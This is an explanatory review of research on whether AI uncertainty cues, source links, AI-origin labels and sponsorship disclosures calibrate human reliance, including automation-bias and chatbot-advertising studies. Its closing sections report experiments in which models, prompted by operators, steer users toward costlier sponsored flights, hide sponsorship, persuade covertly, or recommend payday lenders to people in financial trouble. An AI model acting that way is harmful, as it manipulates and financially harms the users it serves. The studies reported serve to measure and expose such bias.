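Hedges would be more informative if they appeared mainly on doubtful answers. Language models compute a probability for each possible answer, which could help identify the doubtful ones, but users don't normally see these probabilities.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people's ratings separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones as well as the model's own probabilities do. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from three models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while the ratings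 of people who read the models' ordinary explanations were higher only about 60% of the time.

A second group of participants saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They understood these phrases as intended and rated the more confident answers higher. They also rated longer explanations higher, although the extra length did not help them identify wrong answers.

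The wording in this experiment did not depend on the models' probabilities. To estimate what would happen if it did, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match those probabilities. In this subset, people's ratings were closer to the models' true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the study used a system whose wording consistently matched its probabilities, so we don't know whether people would learn to trust such wording or start to ignore it.

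Participants were better at judging the model's answers when the wording matched its confidence, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but knew too little to find a better one.

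A confidence score has the same limitation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which such scores brought people's trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell which answers with the same score were right. A user who would be right at most 70% of the time on their own should accept every answer with an accurate score of 70%, as they might have done without the score.

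The models' probabilities may also be too imprecise to use for warnings that lead people to reject answers. A warning that appeared on 15 of the 20 wrong answers in the worked example would also appear on about 30 of the 80 right ones, as did the warning that lowered the total to 66. This assumes that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model separates them about as well as the models in this study did.

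### Highlighting the doubtful part

A long answer may contain one doubtful figure among many correct ones. Highlighting that figure shows the user what to check, which a score for the whole answer can't do.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. In the first, people researched their decisions with either a traditional search engine or a tool based on a language model. Those with the AI tool finished faster and decided about as accurately as the others when its information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The second experiment tested highlighting based on the model's confidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports that this highlighting substantially increased how often people spotted wrong information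 and made their decisions more accurate, while most other measures stayed about the same.

An experiment with medical questions had less encouraging results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words.

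| | No information | One score | Score for each step | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighted words made people agree with the AI significantly more often overall, by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. People relied on the AI more without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the reverse of what happened with the general notice in the worked example.

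The scores for each step led people to check the web less. They searched on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. But accuracy did not improve, so people had apparently replaced web searches with a check that was no better. Those who saw the scores were also less confident in their own final answers.

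The displays may have failed because the underlying estimates were poor. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates because they wanted to reproduce how current models behave, and these models are often overconfident when wrong.

Word-level highlighting is also limited because a word's probability reflects how predictable the word is, not whether the statement containing it is true. A model may split probability between "large" and "big", giving each a low probability although both are correct. It may also assign a high probability to a common misconception. Participants in this study were divided on the highlighting, though some found it useful for deciding what to verify. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlighting did.

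Highlighting should therefore work best when it marks a specific fact the user can look up, such as a product's dimensions. A word highlighted in red in the middle of an argument gives them much less to check. This may explain why the search experiment succeeded and the other two did not, though the three also differed in their questions, their models and the design of the highlighting.

### Sources and contradictions

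A link to a source makes an answer easier to check, though it doesn't express doubt. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI, called Theta, was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

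| | Answer only | With sources | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67% | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| When Theta was wrong | 22% | 32% | 17% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised people's accuracy in both cases, which none of the uncertainty displays in the medical experiment did. But when given sources without an explanation, people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

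Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful or interested they were. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) still describe low click rates as a challenge in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*. Their study of 57 people found signs that an AI's tone affects how often people use its sources.

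These links were also better than many that users will encounter, because they all led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. That effect would be harmful if the links were bad, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give the answer little support.

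Contradictions inside an answer can also serve as a warning. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, which is wrong, and the populations in its explanation put the share at about half (213 million of 430 million). Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, which occurred in only three explanations, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to agree with a right answer.

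Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This has an advantage over highlighting improbable words, because even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can tell that at least one of two incompatible figures is wrong.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

Most of these experiments used an AI that was wrong much more often than users would normally tolerate. The error rate was 50% in both experiments by Kim and her colleagues, in the medical experiment of 2026, and in the logic questions of *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. The models in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were wrong on 37% to 50% of the selected questions. Researchers choose high error rates because they need enough wrong answers to study, but this also makes warnings look more useful than they would be with an accurate system.

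We can use the published averages to estimate how the results would change with a more accurate AI. A cue that makes people miss some right answers but helps them avoid wrong ones improves overall results only if the AI's accuracy is below a certain level. In the table, we assume that people would respond to a more accurate AI in the same way. Changes are in percentage points of correct final answers.

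| Cue | Change when AI is right | Change when AI is wrong | Raises overall accuracy if the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | −3.0 | +8.4 | less than 74% of the time |
| "It's not clear, but" | −11.7 | +15.2 | less than 57% of the time |
| Sources added to a bare answer | +6.2 | +10.0 | at any rate |
| Explanation removed, sources kept | −6.5 | +8.7 | less than 57% of the time |
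| One uncertainty score | −6.1 | −3.4 | at no rate |
| Highlighted words | +5.9 | −5.6 | more than 49% of the time |

If an AI is right 90% of the time, randomly placed hedges would lower people's accuracy on the hedged questions by about 9 points if the hedges are impersonal and about 2 if they are in the first person. Highlighted words would raise accuracy by almost 5 points because they make people rely on the AI more. They looked harmful in the experiment because they increased agreement with wrong answers.

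These are rough estimates because several of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The figures for hedges compare hedged and unhedged answers within the same group. When Kim and colleagues compared whole groups instead, they found no loss of accuracy on the questions the AI answered correctly, so the real limits for hedges may be higher.

Warnings that follow the AI's confidence would do less damage than warnings placed at random, but they also become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose a warning appears on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the AI is wrong on 500 of 1,000 questions, the warning appears on 300 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so one warning in seven is a false alarm. If the AI is wrong on only 50, it appears on 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about three in four are false alarms. Users who discover this have good reason to stop paying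 attention to the warnings.

Such a warning can still be worthwhile if errors are dangerous and checking is quick. Suppose the 1,000 questions are about drug doses and looking one up takes two minutes. A nurse who checked all 125 flagged answers would spend just over four hours and could catch 30 wrong doses. If she rejected the flagged answers without checking, she would also throw out 95 correct ones.

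## When admitting error raises reliance: operators, clinicians and readers

In one of the medical experiments, highlighting the words a model was unsure of made people agree with the model more often. This may have been an artifact of the display, but admitting fallibility could raise reliance in at least three ways. Users who know why a system fails may forgive mistakes that would otherwise destroy their trust. The admission could also make an advisor seem honest, so that users believe the rest of the advice. And when only some answers carry a warning, users may assume that the others have been checked.

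### Knowing why an aid fails

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had been told why it might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

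A made-up example shows how the same explanation can help one user and harm another. Working alone, a student judges 75 of 100 slides correctly. His aid judges 88 correctly, but he stopped using it after seeing it report soldiers who weren't there. He then learns that it mistakes tree shadows for people. Twenty of the slides have deep shadows, and the aid is right on 12 of those and on 76 of the other 80. If he follows the aid on the 80 clear slides and judges the other 20 himself, he can expect to get 91 right.

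Another student's aid gets only 60 slides right and makes errors of every kind. He hears the same explanation, blames the shadows for every error he has seen, and keeps following the aid. He gets 60 slides right, 15 fewer than he would have alone.

The first student benefits because he learns from the explanation when to doubt the aid, while the second only becomes more forgiving of its errors. Dzindolet and colleagues found that reliance rose even on aids that didn't warrant it, so at least some of their students resembled the second.

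Most fallibility notices don't give a cause, and a bare admission probably wouldn't have the same effect. Students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues had read such an admission, but after seeing their AI advisor argue for four wrong answers, they said they were unlikely to follow it. Every group read the admission, so the experiment can't show whether it made students slightly more willing to follow the advisor, but it clearly didn't lead them to excuse the errors.

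### Stating the error rate

A developer can also disclose how often a system fails. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied this kind of disclosure with an aid for telling friend from foe.

Suppose such a device sends a signal to a radio tag that friendly soldiers carry. If the tag replies, the device shows "friend". If not, it shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken tag. Suppose a soldier meets 100 people, 50 of them friends. If 2% of the tags are broken, 51 people show up as unknown, and one of them is a friend. If 40% are broken, 70 show up as unknown, and 20 of them are friends.

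A notice that the device can fail to recognize friends is true in both cases, so the soldier can't use it to work out whether an "unknown" has a 2% or a 29% chance of being on his own side. He can estimate that chance if he knows the failure rate and has some idea of how many friends are around. A soldier who feared that 40% of tags were broken should rely on the device more after learning that only 2% are, so a rise in reliance after a disclosure is not always a mistake.

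If the broken tags all belong to one unit, the 2% average is badly misleading for anyone who meets that unit. People also may not know how to use an average. Robertson's participants, for example, did no better when they learned the average size of the bias in their advice.

### Seeming honest

The idea that people take an admission as a sign of honesty has the least direct support. The closest evidence on AI is the experiment in which readers who had learned about AI's limitations rated an AI-written article's author as somewhat more credible, but nobody asked them whether they saw the admission as honest.

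Results on conflicts of interest also give this account little support. The blogger's disclosure raised trust mainly by making her look like an expert, and advisees in the first die-roll experiment did not see advisors who disclosed as more honest. People also trusted a doctor no more when he disclosed voluntarily than when the law required it, which suggests that they gave him little credit for candor.

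There is also a reason to expect the effect to fade. A notice is evidence of honesty only if honest companies are more likely to show it than others. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is candid about its product, and that 90% of candid companies and 30% of the rest display a notice. Seeing one should raise his estimate to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Once every company displays the notice, his estimate should stay at 50%. A more specific admission, for example that a system often gets children's drug doses wrong, might still impress him, because a company with something to hide would be reluctant to make it.

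### When silence looks like an all-clear

Research on *automation bias* provides better evidence that people assume unflagged output is sound. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it against other evidence, or even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and *commission errors*, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid.

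*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, as if flying a plane, while watching a map and four gauges. The student had to press the right button whenever the plane passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do, but it stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. These students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

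| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without an aid hardly ever missed the six events, so the events were not hard to spot. Students with the aid missed about two in five, apparently because they waited for the aid to alert them. They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught the errors by glancing at the gauges. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

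The aid was still worth having, because its users handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about 6 fewer when it failed. It would look much worse if the 12 events it failed on had been engine fires.

Users of an aid that monitors gauges, like users of a chatbot that marks its own doubtful answers, may use the presence or absence of an alert to decide when to check for themselves. The experiment by Kim and colleagues, which placed hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" on random answers, showed no sign of this, as people did almost as well on the unhedged answers. Hedging half of the answers may have made the whole system seem unreliable, whereas users of an aid that alerts them correctly nearly every time learn to assume that all is well when there is no alert.

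The students in Skitka's study guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Overestimating its accuracy therefore doesn't explain the results. Telling them its real error rate would have given them reason to trust it more, and they might have checked the gauges even less.

Students who believed that the aid erred more often made fewer mistakes. (Skitka states the opposite at one point in her summary, but her description of the correlations supports this reading.) Doubt may not be the reason, since students who checked the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more mistakes.

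Every student with an aid had heard that it was fallible, so the experiment can't show whether the warning reduced errors, only that many remained. The students also had little at stake, as they took part for course credit.

Airline pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

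### Warnings, orders, training and accountability

Skitka's second experiment tested several ways to prevent these errors. In it, 144 students did the same task alone or in pairs, making 96 crews. All of them learned that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not. A third of the crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another third that they must. The remaining third also had to check, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

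| What crews learned | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and what errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

The lesson about errors led crews to follow a third fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed more than two in five. Skitka reports that the lesson also worked significantly better than the order to check, but this is less certain. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between those two was only about one and a half standard errors, given the spread of the results, and could easily be chance. The difference between the lesson group and the first group is more secure, at about three standard errors.

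For half of the crews, the aid also added the word "Verify" to every instruction. This reminder, similar to the one under ChatGPT's answers to check important information, had no significant effect. With 48 crews in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, a reduction of up to about three-quarters of an error. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference either. This may be because people in groups often make less effort, and the copilots also had multiplication problems to solve.

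None of these measures significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. This makes sense for the "Verify" prompt, which appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so users got no reminder to check when the aid failed to alert them.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, regardless of their group. But the researchers found this pattern only when they explored the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

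The evidence differs for two kinds of experience. The first is experience of the aid's failures. After seeing errors, Dzindolet's students became more distrustful of good aids as well as bad ones. Doctors may not learn the right lesson either, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

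The other is professional experience. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
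|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but still got fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions right. The pattern is less consistent outside this study. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* notes that people rely less on technology as they grow more confident in their own decisions, but that familiarity with a system can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information from it.

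### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training, far more than any notice provides, on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and, if they wanted it, advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning.

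| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so.

The averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, doctors in the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 90.5% in the first group. So the second group must have ignored or overruled the bad advice more often than not, but they still made many more mistakes.

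The researchers attribute the drop to automation bias, but part of it may come from losing good advice. The first group had good advice on every case and the second had it on all but three, so even a doctor who ignored ChatGPT's errors would have lacked help that the first group received. If doctors working alone would also have diagnosed 62% of those three cases correctly, the planted errors had no net effect on accuracy. A group without ChatGPT would have settled this, but the trial didn't include one.

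The trial did not vary a notice or the training either. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show that the course failed. Skitka's first experiment likewise can't show that her warning failed. The trial does show that doctors who knew how to question a language model still did worse when its advice was wrong. A pilot exercise with second-year medical students, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), had a similar result. After a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, the students could not reliably tell when AI had helped their diagnoses and when it had harmed them.

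Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) did test a form of disclosure, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, an accuracy rating for its advice on each case, and a green-to-red traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

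This is one of the better results for any disclosure about AI, but Qazi and colleagues did not test the benchmark figure and the ratings separately, so it isn't clear which helped. It was probably the ratings, because a doctor can't tell from a single figure for the whole system which three cases to worry about. The medical students' trial used ChatGPT's ordinary notice, which included neither a benchmark figure nor ratings.

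The ratings may also work less well in practice. They come from other models, which were tested on errors that people had inserted into ChatGPT's advice. When ChatGPT makes its own mistakes, models trained on similar text may make the same ones, and the light would then be green. Doctors who had learned to rely on the light would have less reason to look further, as Skitka's students had when their aid was silent.

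### Labels that name AI as the source

A label that admits no error can still make false information seem more credible. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, styled like posts on the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from accurate articles and four from rumors that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked. A survey platform randomly decided whether each post had a red label at the top reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI." Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

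The table gives the average ratings that Lin and Zhang's statistical model predicts, as differences from the rating of a true post with a label.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | +0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 |

The label lowered credibility ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. Without the label, people rated true posts 0.8 points higher than false ones, but with it the difference was 0.09 points and not significant.

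The label made false posts about food about 1.1 points more credible to people with average attitudes to AI, which implies a much smaller effect, near 0.4 points, for false posts about disease. People who disliked AI were less affected, but they still found the false food posts 0.7 points more credible with the label. There were only two false posts on each topic, so an oddity in one could have had a large influence. Lin and Zhang found no important differences between the posts, but they acknowledge that eight posts are too few for a sensitive test.

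They attribute this to people seeing machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, and as cold, which makes a true post that tries to explain something less credible. They did not measure either belief. They also suggest that Chinese readers are more optimistic about AI, which would explain why their results differ from studies in Western countries, where such labels have mostly lowered the credibility of true and false posts alike.

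Whatever explains the result, it is little evidence of how people respond to notices of error. The label gives only a post's origin, so a reader who thinks AI is accurate can reasonably take it as a recommendation. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is harder to read that way. The distinction matters for policy because China now requires labels of origin and the EU's AI Act also requires disclosure, partly in the hope that people will read AI's output more critically.

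The experiment is also weak evidence on whether readers assume that someone has checked unlabeled posts. If they did, both true and false posts should have seemed more credible without the label, but the false ones seemed less credible. Everyone saw a mixture of labeled and unlabeled posts, so we can't tell how people would have rated the same posts if labels had never appeared. The lack of this label would also suggest only that a person had written the post.

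Lin and Zhang propose, but did not test, adding a second label, such as "This information has not been independently verified; please interpret with caution." An experiment could show readers only the label of origin, only the caution, both or neither. Comparing the groups would show whether the caution removes the credibility that the word "AI" gave to the false posts, and whether it lowers the credibility of the true ones even more.

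## When the company behind an AI advisor gains from its advice

A user who reads that a chatbot can make mistakes learns nothing about whether the company behind it profits from its answers. Fact-checking the answers may not reveal this either. If a hotel chain has paid for a recommendation, the chatbot could describe the chain's hotels accurately but slant its advice by leaving out other hotels.

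### How a company's interests reach an answer

An advertiser can buy space beside or below an answer without affecting the answer, or pay to have its product listed first. The company that runs the chatbot can also have the model promote the product in its own words, for example through the *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally doesn't see.

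Promotion inside chatbot conversations appeals to advertisers. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes research with a Google coauthor on how chatbots can time and embed ads without interrupting the dialogue. But *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) points out that disclosure rules are harder to enforce when sponsored text is woven into live answers, and that very prominent labels can make users less satisfied. It adds that developers need practical ways to remove sponsored content from a model that has already been trained on it.

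A company can have a conflict of interest even without outside advertisers. An airline's chatbot advises customers on the airline's own fares, and a shop's assistant recommends what the shop sells. General-purpose chatbots have a similar conflict when someone asks which AI model to use for coding. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) audited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for bias toward their own makers in such recommendations.

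### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, according to TechTactician's *ChatGPT Ads Are Rolling Out*. The test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest paid tier at $8 a month. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to label every ad as sponsored and separate it visually from the answer. It picks ads to match the topic of the conversation. Free users can opt out of ads by accepting fewer free messages a day.

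Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer. When the test began, OpenAI said it would not show ads just after a user had generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. OpenAI's help page now describes a test of ads during image generation.

On the same page, OpenAI states that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers. If so, users have no bias in the answers to correct for, and the label only has to keep them from mistaking ads for advice. They have to take the company's word for this because they can't inspect the model's instructions.

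Microsoft's Bing Chat carried ads before ChatGPT did. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bing Chat was already showing them by 2024. Google places ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results.

### Whether users notice, and whether a label helps

Tang and colleagues also tested ads inside a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and could work products into its replies. They asked 179 people to use it for about 11 minutes, mostly on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and some saw ads with a "Sponsored" button that opened an explanation.

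In each group shown ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant felt that "it was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the label said they hadn't noticed it, and at most four people clicked on it. More people than that asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them, so a disclosure might reach more users if the chatbot could answer such questions itself.

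In Tang and colleagues' study, people found GPT-4o's answers with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than its answers without ads, partly because they mistook the brand names for references. GPT-4o was the stronger of the two models tested. Labeling the ads lowered these ratings, but not below those for answers without ads. These comparisons are rough because each group had only about 30 people per model.

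In a much larger experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers each pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books they showed to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. Afterwards, they could name the books they thought the system had favored. The last column gives the average share of the books each person named that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

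| | Chose a sponsored book | Named books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

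Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose them. The ads OpenAI describes are more like the neutral placement than the persuasion, although nobody in this experiment saw ads below an answer.

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise). Persuasion had raised the share about 41 points above chance, so the best estimate is that disclosure removed about a seventh of the effect, but it could have removed more than a third. The researchers also recruited the people who saw labels about three weeks after those who did not, so assignment to the two groups was not fully random.

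Labels may do so little partly because they mark only the sponsored book, while much of the slant was in how the models described the other books. The models wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they often added caveats to the unsponsored ones. Conversations in which the model played down the alternatives were the most likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book.

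People who followed the labeled recommendations were not necessarily making a mistake, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and they were no worse on average than the others. When participants could swap their book for $1, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. So the experiment can't show whether a label would protect people from an inferior product. The earlier index fund experiment did use an inferior product, and disclosing the bank's bonus did not help investors avoid it, though the researchers hadn't told them which fund earned the bonus.

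Salvi and colleagues also found a sign that their labels conveyed less than a full explanation did. Even among participants who had seen the warning and the labels, the share who kept their book fell by 5 percentage points after the researchers explained how the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

### What models do with a conflict of interest

When a company gives its chatbot a sponsor, the advice also depends on how the model treats the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the assistant favor airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model chose between recommending a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

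In a second task, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they did not say it was sponsored 65% of the time. The table gives averages across the study's conditions for five of the models.

| | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when bringing up a sponsored flight |
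|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude recommended the expensive flight least often but hardly ever mentioned sponsorship, while Grok recommended it most often and frequently mentioned sponsorship. A test that looked only at disclosure would therefore rank Grok first, even though its recommendations cost customers the most. Missing disclosures are also easier to fix than the recommendations, because a company can use its own software to add a sponsorship label, whatever the model writes.

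The models stated no false facts about the flights, so a customer who checked the details would have found no errors. But on average, they recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Letting the models reason before answering widened this gap.

The most serious failures occurred when a customer in financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which charge very high interest on short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested recommended a lender at least 60% of the time. The tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so at most 1% of the time, so a model does not have to comply with such a prompt.

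Instructions to put customers first helped with many models, but often only partly. They mostly backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and they differed so much that the results are a poor guide to any newer model.

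Users can reduce this bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the study's experiments on twelve models and found that adding about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's request removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The added text asks for a table, which puts the prices side by side. It did not solve the problem of harmful products such as the payday loans. Users also need a reason to ask for a table, and a disclosure could supply one. Unlike the word "Sponsored", a label that told people to request a comparison would give them a way to correct for the bias.

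Wu and colleagues also varied the customer's wealth and the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20% of the price. Most models adjusted their recommendations to the customer's wealth but responded less consistently to the size of the commission. The human advisors in the coin and dot experiments kept the money they earned by misleading people. The amount at stake may matter less for a model, which keeps no money and whose slant in these tests came from an instruction.

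No study appears to have tested whether a model changes its advice when told that users know about its conflict of interest, and moral licensing in people is no reason to assume it would. The closest evidence is the book experiment, in which the models used almost the same persuasive techniques with or without labels, though they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But they had instructions to persuade in both cases, which limited how much their behavior could differ.

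### Whom the notice protects

Companies also post notices to protect themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake. After that decision, Business Law Today advised companies that use AI tools to warn consumers of any limitations.

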